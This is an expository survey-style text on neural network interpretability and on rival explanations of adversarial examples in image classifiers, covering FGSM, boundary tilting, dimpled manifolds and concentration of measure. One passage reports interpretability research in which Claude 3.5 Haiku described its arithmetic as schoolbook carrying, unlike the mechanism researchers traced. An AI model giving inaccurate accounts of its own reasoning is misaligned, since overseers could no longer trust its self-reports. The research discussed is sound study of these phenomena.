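A certificate can show that a network's answer is stable without making the network any easier to understand. To explain what such understanding would involve, Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

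A program can have one kind without the others. Programmers can know exactly what their code is meant to do and still be mistaken about how it does it. Creel gives the example of two standard cosmology software packages whose coding errors came to light only when scientists compared their results. A cosmic ray can also flip a bit in a telescope's memory, and reading the program won't reveal it. Cloudflare's crashes seem to belong with this last example.

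Anyone with a neural network's weights and an input image can inspect the arithmetic of a single run. Creel argues that one could follow thousands of neurons through the layers to the final answer and still not know why the network classifies successfully or how much each neuron contributes. One can understand the learning algorithm without understanding the algorithm it produced. In these terms, the nine-weight network above is functionally transparent because one sentence about a margin describes everything it does, whereas nobody has such a sentence for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

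Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suspect that there may never be a short explanation of how a trained network works. They observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand those lines and teach them to students, but training then sets millions of weights, which are hard to summarise. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to never lose. People have tried for centuries to reduce Go to a short set of instructions, with little success. Researchers have compressed ImageNet networks but have not readily got them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, still far more than anyone could read as an explanation.

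Lillicrap and Kording argue that the complexity comes from the world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and these facts don't follow from any general principle. A network that recognises balloons has to store something similar. They conclude that, at least for now, people understand networks best through what produces them, such as the architecture, the training procedure and the measure of error.

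This argument is plausible as a claim about complete descriptions, but it doesn't explain adversarial examples. The researchers who discovered them understood the training code and were still surprised. Someone can know how networks are trained without knowing why the resulting networks all have the same weakness. Still, the argument gives a reason to look for the explanation in the training data and procedure rather than in one network's individual weights.

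Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that researchers may find an intermediate language in which trained networks become readable. This is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a network compute. Some of its findings suggest that training can produce compact solutions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts getting new ones right. The network typically becomes simpler as this happens, as though it had replaced a long list of answers with a rule.

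Researchers have also recovered mechanisms from much larger networks. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the approximate size of the total, another computed its last digit, 5, and the two together gave 95. When asked to describe its method, the model instead gave the one that children learn at school, carrying the 1. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One obstacle to such work is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

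*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework. The field's clearest successes also tend to involve tasks for which a short rule exists, such as arithmetic, so they do little to refute the argument about balloons. But explaining adversarial examples may not require a readable account of the whole network, just as Cloudflare's engineers did not need one of their whole program.

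## A panda classified as a gibbon: explanations from the shape of the decision boundary

The best-known adversarial example began as a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, classified correctly with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every number in the image up or down by 0.007. The new image looks identical to a person, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. On the scale GoogLeNet uses, 0.007 is roughly one brightness step, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

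Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear classifiers. This was almost the opposite of Szegedy's earlier guess that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets, which would require a very irregular decision boundary. The linear explanation doesn't depend on what individual neurons compute, and its central step is simple arithmetic.

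### How small changes add up

Suppose an attacker can change each input of a linear classifier by up to ε. To raise the score (the weighted sum of the inputs) as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \,\varepsilon\, \mathrm{sgn}(w_i) = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

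Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount.

An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 numbers. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 0.007, each number contributes only 0.00007 to the shift, but 150,528 contributions in the same direction add up to about 10.5. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, the contributions mostly cancel. Their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, about 388 here, so the shift is around 0.03.

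Suppose the classifier has two classes and turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic formula. A score of 5 then means 99.3% confidence in the first class. The aligned perturbation can cut this to 0.4%, while the random one typically changes it by about 0.02 percentage points. This would explain why random noise is so much less effective than a computed perturbation of the same size. It would also explain why large images are vulnerable to such faint changes, since aligned signs typically shift the score 388 times as much as random ones for an ImageNet photograph, but only 28 times as much for a handwritten digit with 784 numbers.

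Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply. Designers favour nearly linear parts, such as ReLU neurons, because they make networks easier to train. The nine-weight network in the previous section, for example, is exactly linear near the input (0.8, 0.7).

### An attack in one step

If a network is nearly linear around an image, an attacker needs to compute the gradient only once. The resulting attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

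$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a single step of projected gradient descent, as large as the limit ε allows. For a two-class linear classifier, it finds the worst perturbation within that limit. One such classifier, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, misclassified 99% of images after an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25. That is a large change, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them easily. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% at the same ε, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

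A fast attack that assumes linearity probably wouldn't work this well on networks that were nothing like linear. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by varying ε for a single digit and plotting the network's score for each class. The scores changed almost linearly with ε. Once the answer was wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

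Adversarial training on FGSM examples, with a larger network, cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random changes of ±ε barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2%. This fits the arithmetic, because random changes mostly cancel and so rarely make an image harder to classify.

The linear explanation could also explain transfer. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a perturbation aligned with one network's weights should be roughly aligned with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial digits for a deep network and giving them to a linear model and an RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to certain stored points. They compared each simpler model with the deep network on the digits both got wrong. The linear model chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6%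 of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. With ten digits to choose from, 54.3% is still high agreement for a model that is supposed to be different, and the researchers accepted that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

RBF networks also show what happens without linearity, the supposed cause. Under FGSM, a simple one got 55.4% of digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Removing linearity did change the behaviour, but it didn't lead to a repair, because RBF networks generalise poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues built more powerful models with enough nonlinearity to resist attack, they couldn't get those models to fit even the training data.

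### Where the linear explanation falls short

If a network were exactly linear throughout the permitted range, its gradient would be the same everywhere and no attack could do better than a single step. In practice, many small steps cause far more errors. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 32.7% of images correctly under FGSM, which takes one step, but only 3.5% under projected gradient descent, which takes many, with the same ε. When they trained a network on FGSM examples, it classified 95.1% correctly under FGSM and none under projected gradient descent. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, likewise describes FGSM as underestimating how vulnerable networks are.

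The nine-weight network shows how a single step can miss an adversarial example within range. At (0.6, 0.7) its score is 0.5 and only the neuron h1 is above zero. The gradient is 1 for both inputs, so FGSM with ε = 0.2 lowers both, giving (0.4, 0.5). The score there is 0.2, so the answer is still A. But (0.8, 0.5) is also within range, and its score of −0.1 makes it B. The gradient at the starting point doesn't include the effect of h2, because h2 is zero there. An attack that starts from a random point in the range, such as (0.75, 0.65), and takes small steps will reach (0.8, 0.5).

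ImageNet networks also behave nonlinearly over larger distances. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for every ε from 2 to 32. If the networks were linear, a perturbation 16 times as large would change the score 16 times as much, and the error rate should have climbed towards 100%.

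Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made the more basic objection that increasing the number of inputs increases the score itself as well as the shift in the score. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations needed to fool them were equally visible, although the larger images had more than 50 times as many pixels.

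This shows that high dimension alone is not enough to make a classifier more vulnerable, but it doesn't refute the argument. Enlarging a digit adds no detail, so the weights match the image as well as before. If the weights had little to do with the image, the score would grow much more slowly than the shift, roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. Whether larger images are more vulnerable depends on what the classifier has learned from the extra inputs.

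Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight all the pixels on the right equally. The smallest perturbation that changes its answer turns the whole right half from black to mid-grey, which anyone would notice. Turning it fully white produces a genuine member of the other class. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linear behaviour in high dimensions can't be sufficient for adversarial examples, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues had claimed.

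### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples result from the angle of the decision boundary. Suppose every image consists of two numbers, x1 and x2. x1 is always 1 in class A and always −1 in class B, while x2 stays between −0.01 and 0.01 in both classes.

The boundary x1 = 0 separates the classes and is a distance of 1 from the point (1, 0). The boundary x1 + 50·x2 = 0 also classifies every image correctly, because 50·x2 always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. But this boundary is tilted so far that it runs almost alongside the data, and it passes within 0.02 of (1, 0). Lowering x2 by 0.03 makes the total 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which changes the answer to B. Both boundaries would score the same on a test set, since no ordinary image has such a low x2.

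Real images have many directions like x2, in which the data hardly vary. The corner pixels of a handwritten digit, for example, are nearly always black. Tanay and Griffin showed that tilting the boundary can have little effect on accuracy when the data follow a normal distribution. If the variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in the other, a tilt from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data.

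They proposed that training tilts the boundary because of overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidents of its training examples. They went back to the black-and-white problem and replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no rule can classify reliably. A classifier with a suitable penalty on large weights (a form of regularisation) misclassified some of these images but kept its boundary close to the sensible one. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted every training image by tilting its boundary 97% of the way to a right angle. Barely visible noise could then fool it, much like the noise that fools GoogLeNet.

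On the 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty raised the tilt steadily from 4.8% of a right angle to 92%. Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same problem and that better regularisation might fix it. They said they didn't know how to regularise a deep network in this way.

Some of their own results are hard to reconcile with the overfitting part of the explanation. When they rescaled each pixel by how much it varied, a standard step before training, the error rate on test digits fell to 1.2%, but the boundary tilted by 95% of a right angle and the classifier became much easier to fool. Transfer is also hard to explain, because it is not obvious why a network trained on different images would share a tilt that comes from accidents in one training set. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial digits transferred less well between networks trained on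 separate halves of the data, but many still transferred.

Tilting doesn't depend on overfitting, and later researchers have used the idea without assuming that the network overfits. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. Perturbations would then have to follow directions in which real images vary, which might be why perturbations look more meaningful for adversarially trained networks.

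### A boundary that clings to the images

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) gives another geometric argument, about how many pixels an attacker needs to change. A network of ReLU neurons is linear within each of many small regions. If it has m classes, it has m scores, and adjusting about m inputs is usually enough to move all the scores in any direction. When the image enters a new region, the attacker recalculates and adjusts the same inputs again. In experiments on handwritten digits, changing the same 11 pixels in different ways could make the network classify a digit as any other. But the argument limits only the number of pixels changed, not the size of each change, so it doesn't cover the panda, where every pixel value changed slightly.

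Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, start from the fact that natural images fill very little of the space of possible images. Researchers often describe natural images as lying on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel trained a small network to separate red and blue clusters of points, which stand for images. The points lay on a flat sheet halfway up a box, with the clusters in a chessboard pattern. The network's decision boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, rather than separating the colours with vertical walls as one might expect. The researchers named the boundary's shallow dents "dimples".

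"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" proposes that training does this in two phases. The boundary starts in a random position, perhaps well above the sheet of paper. Training pushes it down wherever it is on the wrong side of a cluster and leaves it alone elsewhere, so it quickly moves close to the sheet. Training then slowly makes the dimples. A boundary that only needs to dip slightly can be much simpler than one with a wall around every cluster, provided that the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction.

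An attacker can therefore move a short distance straight up or down instead of crossing the paper to a cluster of the other colour. Since that direction has little to do with what distinguishes a panda from a gibbon, the perturbation looks like noise. In this model, adversarial training deepens the dimples, so the boundary has to turn more sharply between clusters. This would explain why such training is harder and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

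The behaviour is easy to see in two or three dimensions but harder to establish for photographs. For a CIFAR-10 network, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. This fits the two phases, but the distance was already small before training began.

Shamir and colleagues also compared attacks that could move in any direction with attacks that could move only off the manifold or only along it. No one knows the exact manifold of natural images, so they approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance needed was about 0.30 for unrestricted attacks, 0.305 for off-manifold attacks and 1.87 for on-manifold attacks. The on-manifold attacks also made recognisable changes, such as shortening an aeroplane's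 wings to make it more like a bird.

These results seem to support the model, but they are weaker than they look. In a space with n dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a surface with only k. If a flat boundary had a completely random orientation, an attacker confined to the surface would have to go about √(n/k) times as far as an unrestricted one:

| Images | Dimensions of the space | Dimensions of the approximate manifold | Extra distance with a random boundary | Extra distance measured |
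|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 times | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 times | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 times | 5.7 times |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the extra distance was greater than a random boundary would produce. Shamir and colleagues found the same pattern when they made a similar comparison for the directions of ordinary perturbations. The approximation is also crude, because the autoencoder's copies of the CIFAR-10 images were an average distance of 7.88 from the originals, about 26 times the length of a typical perturbation. The model also does not explain transfer, which Shamir and colleagues call the main open problem.

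### Whether adversarial examples leave the manifold

According to the dimpled manifold model, adversarial examples lie off the manifold of natural images. But in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues had already found adversarial examples on the data manifold itself, in an artificial problem with two concentric spheres.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, replied that the spheres had too few training points, so some errors on them were to be expected. They instead sampled two concentric circles densely and placed them in spaces with more and more dimensions, setting all the extra coordinates to zero. The circles remained just as easy to tell apart, but the networks became steadily easier to fool. They attribute this to the codimension, which is the dimension of the space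 minus the dimension of the manifold. Each extra dimension gives an attacker another direction in which to move a point off the manifold.

They also measured the angle of the perturbations. In 11 dimensions, 97% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with only about 41% of random directions. This is good evidence that the attacks leave the manifold. In 501 dimensions, 93% were within 10 degrees, but this is little evidence because nearly all random directions are that close to perpendicular.

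A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of the closest training example, resisted these attacks almost perfectly at every codimension. The attacker had computed the perturbations for the neural networks, so a harder test was possible. But on such data the nearest-neighbour boundary runs about midway between the circles, regardless of the number of extra dimensions. Extra dimensions therefore allow a learned boundary to come close to the data but do not force it to.

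*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) reported both kinds of adversarial example. To get a manifold they knew exactly, the researchers generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts by shifting, rotating, scaling and slanting them. They attacked these images in the usual way, then looked for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial image. That point was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had usually gone straight off the manifold.

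They then searched on the manifold for slightly different rotations or slants that a network would get wrong. These existed but were harder to find. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary errors on new images, and training on them made networks more accurate. More training data also reduced these errors, but it had no clear effect on robustness to the usual attacks. That counts against the idea that ordinary overfitting causes both these errors and the vulnerability to the usual attacks.

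So the two sides were partly describing different kinds of error. The usual attacks seem to produce images off the manifold, at least when researchers know where the manifold is. But a network that makes errors on natural images will also make some errors on the manifold, close to images it classifies correctly. The distinction is much less certain for real photographs, because researchers can only approximate their manifold.

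### Measuring the boundary

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary without assuming a manifold. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest path to the boundary, then the shortest path at right angles to the first, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also tried random combinations of these directions.

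The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction, and the boundary usually stayed close between those directions too. In tests on networks with ordinary training, even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see. This is further evidence that adversarial examples fill broad regions, as Goodfellow and colleagues claimed, rather than isolated pockets. But fifty directions are a small fraction of the 3,072 dimensions, and the search chose those in which the boundary was closest.

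Paiton and colleagues also measured how sharply the boundary curves. Adversarial training moved it further from the images, as expected, but also made it flatter. The dimpled manifold model seems to predict a more curved boundary, since deeper dimples would have sharper curves. Mądry and colleagues had also expected a robust boundary to curve more. The measurements cover only points near a limited number of images and between pairs of them, so those predictions could still hold elsewhere on the boundary.

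The flatter boundaries of more robust networks count against the claim that networks are "too linear", but they are consistent with the arithmetic behind it. A linear classifier is easy to fool when ε times the sum of its absolute weights is large compared with its score. A classifier with the same score but smaller weights is just as linear and harder to fool.

In a small study of clothing images, Durgule recorded every step of repeated attacks on adversarially trained networks and found that how smoothly an attack progresses is also a poor guide to robustness. The loss rose in much the same way, and successive gradients agreed about equally well, in networks that differed substantially in robust accuracy. The number of steps needed to change a network's answer better distinguished the more robust networks from the less robust ones.

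In Paiton and colleagues' networks, the training method affected the decision boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the accuracy on test images did.

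## Two concentric spheres: explanations from high-dimensional geometry and limited data

Gilmer and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples may be harder to eliminate than a misplaced decision boundary, which better training should correct. They argued that in a space with many dimensions, a classifier that makes even a few errors can have an error close to almost every input. They studied this on an artificial problem because they knew exactly where its data lay, which they did not know for photographs.

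### Errors that 20 million tests missed

Each input is a point with 500 coordinates. Half the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and the other half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The task is to identify which sphere a point is on. A programmer could do this in one line of code, by computing the point's distance from the centre and comparing it with 1.15. This rule makes no errors, and no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.15 can change its output.

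Gilmer and colleagues instead trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It correctly classified all 20 million new test points, 10 million from each sphere. Then they attacked it with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point after every step to keep it on its sphere. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of only 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, though some may have existed.

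A simpler network helps explain how such errors can be so rare yet so close. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squashed along each of 500 axes. One number per axis describes the stretching, and the network is perfect only if all 500 numbers lie between about 0.59 and 1. They all did when the network was trained on a constant supply of new points. When Gilmer and colleagues limited the training set to a million points, well over half of the numbers fell outside the range, but the estimated error rate was still below one in 10 billion. A random point extends a little way along every axis, so the faults along different axes average out, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards the faulty axes.

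Training can even introduce these faults. Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network from weights that made no errors and trained it on the same limited data. After 1,000 steps, the average loss had fallen, but adversarial examples had appeared. This can happen because training lowers the average loss, even if the worst case gets worse.

### Why a small region is close to almost everything

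The geometric argument relies on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any region that holds a modest share of the points is close to nearly all the others. Ordinary globes lack this property. On a globe of radius 1, the northernmost 1% of the surface is a cap above a height of 0.98, and it is 1.37 from the equator, measured along the surface.

On a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1. The average square is therefore 1/500, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045. A point's height is one of its coordinates, so nearly all points lie close to the equator, whichever direction counts as north. Their heights roughly follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.045. The top 1% of a normal distribution begins 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which here is a height of 0.104.

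So if a classifier misclassifies 1% of this sphere and the errors form a cap, a typical point is only about 0.10 from an error. By comparison, two random points are about 1.41 apart, because their directions are almost perpendicular, which makes the distance close to √(1² + 1²).

A cap is also the most favourable shape for the classifier. Mathematicians had proved in 1977 that, of all regions of a given size, a cap has the greatest average distance from the points of the sphere. Errors in any other arrangement are closer on average. From this, Gilmer and colleagues derived a limit that applies to every classifier, whatever its design. If a classifier has accuracy p of at least 50% on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is

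$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here E is the set of errors, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations, as it did in randomised smoothing. The O allows for a constant factor, which was close to 1 in their simulations. The distance grows slowly as the error rate falls. To double it from 0.104 to 0.208, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000.

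Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the limit, so on this problem the networks were about as robust as their accuracy allowed.

The theorem explains why errors are nearby but not why they occur at all, since the one-line rule makes none. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) points out that only one quantity matters in the spheres problem, and conjectures that the difficulty comes from the type of model. Gilmer and colleagues accept that enough data and a suitable model can remove the adversarial examples, as happened with their simpler network.

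Some other natural choices of model also fail. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that a nearest-neighbour classifier misclassifies points on the outer sphere. This is because a point on the outer sphere is about 1.84 from a random point on the same sphere but only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one.

### Claims about every classifier

Other researchers extended the argument beyond spheres. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered images whose numbers run from 0 to 1, which fill a cube with one dimension per number. Take any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. The chance that a random image from this class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a misclassified image is at least

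$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where U is the highest density of the class, compared with spreading it evenly over the whole cube. For an evenly spread class, U is 1, so at least 99.97% of images are misclassified or within a distance of 1 of an error. With 3,072 numbers per image, two random points in the cube are typically more than 22 apart.

However, the guarantee depends on U. Suppose each number in a class of images stays in one particular half of its range. The class then fills only 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula gives no guarantee until ε exceeds about 18, far above the usual limit of 0.5. Real images are probably packed far more tightly than this, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

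Shafahi and colleagues recognised this and called the question in their title "ill-posed". They wrote that every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but that the limit depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance. They also compared CIFAR-10 with handwritten digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which gives the two problems almost the same number of dimensions. Networks for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attributed at least part of the difference to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10's images.

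Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that a smooth function generates each image from a list of random numbers, so that small changes to the list make only small changes to the image. Lists drawn from a normal distribution concentrate much as points on a sphere do. Any division of the lists into classes therefore leaves most of them near a boundary, and the images they generate are near one too.

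For CIFAR-10, using a generator with 100 random numbers as input, they calculated that any classifier could be fooled on at least a quarter of images by a perturbation with an L2 norm at most 10% of the image's. In their tests, 0.02% was enough to fool an ordinary network on a quarter of images, and 0.2% was enough after adversarial training. The calculated limit is 500 times the size of the perturbations that fooled the ordinary network, so the theory can't explain why those perturbations are so small.

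The same assumption could also explain transfer. If two classifiers agree on nearly all images, most images have a single perturbation that fools both. But this proof has the same weakness, because it covers perturbations much larger than the ones that transfer in practice.

Schmidt and colleagues objected that the argument of Fawzi and colleagues applies equally to human vision, so it doesn't explain why people still recognise images that fool networks. Fawzi and colleagues had already concluded that if people are robust to small perturbations, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

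*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves the most general version. If inputs come from any space with concentration of measure, a classifier with even a small error rate, such as 1%, has errors close to most inputs. The proof expands the error region until it covers half the space, then nearly all of it. If an input consists of n independent parts, an attacker usually needs to change only on the order of √n of them to cause an error. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and the paper leaves open whether natural images satisfy the concentration condition.

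### Testing the theory on natural images

Natural images are not spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, so the theorems apply to them only if they concentrate in a similar way. Mądry and colleagues had already produced evidence against this when adversarial training made their CIFAR-10 network far more robust without any new images, even though its error rate on ordinary images rose. If the normally trained network had been at a limit like the one for the spheres, the higher error rate would have meant less robustness.

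Gilmer and colleagues found similar evidence in handwritten digits. They looked for a flat boundary that would cut off 1% of the digits while staying as far as possible from the rest. The average distance from a digit to the region beyond this boundary was 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an error rate of 1.4% and errors at an average distance of about 5.0, which is probably an overestimate because attacks can miss the nearest error. A network with so few errors therefore need not have them so close to the digits. Digits vary mostly along about 100 directions, so errors can lie far out along one of these, whereas points on a sphere vary equally in all directions.

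Gilmer and colleagues concluded that robustness on digits could improve without the error rate falling. They added that even if a limit like theirs held for other images, it would mean only that better robustness required better accuracy.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a more systematic test. Their method searches a dataset for a region that contains a given share of the images but has as few other images as possible within distance ε of it. A classifier that made errors everywhere in this region and nowhere else would be the most robust possible with that error rate. For most settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found a large gap between this ideal and the best adversarially trained networks, and concluded that concentration of measure was not the only cause of vulnerability. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023),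 a later estimate put the achievable robustness even higher, which widened the gap.

These estimates allow errors to fall anywhere, including in places where no sensible classifier would make them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a realistic limit must also account for the labels. Such a limit could be lower, so some of the gap may be impossible to close in practice.

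Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if nearly all the images of at least one class fit into a tiny part of the space, whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. They inferred that natural images probably are packed this tightly, since people classify them fairly robustly. They also proved that a robust classifier does exist if each class has such a region and the regions are far enough apart. In their example on a sphere, one class is crowded around a single point, Shafahi and colleagues' result no longer guarantees adversarial examples, and a flat boundary is robust.

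This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, which assume that the data are more spread out. It also doesn't provide a way to train the robust classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, says that the bound for spheres is probably not enough by itself to explain adversarial examples in practice.

### Errors in random noise

Networks also make mistakes on images with a lot of random noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used these mistakes to connect the geometry to real photographs. For a linear classifier, the error rate in noise exactly determines the distance to the decision boundary, by the same formula as in randomised smoothing.

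If the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, the boundary is 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, because the noise changes all 3,072 numbers in the image. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is, even though the classifier gets most noisy copies right.

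Neural networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula worked fairly well for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For most images, the nearest error that projected gradient descent found was at about the distance the formula predicted. For example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda image "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong class found a much closer error, at 0.024.

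They also gave a theorem that holds for any classifier, but it limits the distance from a noisy image to the nearest error, not from the original photograph. The networks were close to this limit. Unlike the results for clean images, this suggests that geometry largely accounts for adversarial examples near noisy images, given how many noisy images the networks get wrong.

If adversarial errors and errors in noise have the same source, a remedy for one should help with the other. Adversarial training made CIFAR-10 networks more accurate in noise, and training on noisy images made them somewhat harder to attack. Several published defences that stronger attacks had broken did not improve accuracy in noise. But Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network resisted small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also reduced accuracy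 on images with severely altered contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Ford and colleagues' results make adversarial examples less surprising, but they don't explain why networks misclassify noisy images that people can recognize. Training on noisy images did not fully solve the problem. With σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way correctly classified 99.9% of noisy versions of its training images but only 77.5% of noisy versions of test images.

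### Too few examples

Schmidt and colleagues found the same pattern in adversarial training. A network trained on CIFAR-10 resisted attacks on nearly all its training images, but it was only 47% accurate on test images under attack, compared with about 87% on unperturbed ones. They proposed that learning to be robust takes more examples than learning to be accurate, and proved this for a simple problem.

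In their Gaussian model, each class is a cloud of points around a centre, and the two centres are exact opposites. Suppose each point has 10,000 coordinates, each coordinate of class A's centre is 1 or −1, and every coordinate of every point includes random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single coordinate gives almost no information about the class, but all 10,000 together give plenty.

The coordinates of a single example from class A can serve as the weights of a linear classifier. The class centre is part of both the example and any new point from class A, and this contributes 10,000 to the new point's score. The noise mostly cancels, typically adding or subtracting about 2,600, so the score is almost always positive and the classifier gets fewer than one point in 10,000 wrong.

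An attacker who may change each coordinate by up to 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the linear explanation. Because the weights are mostly noise, their average absolute size is about 4.1, not 1. The attack therefore lowers the score by about 10,200, and roughly half of all points are misclassified. Averaging four examples removes enough noise from the weights to raise accuracy under this attack above 99.9%.

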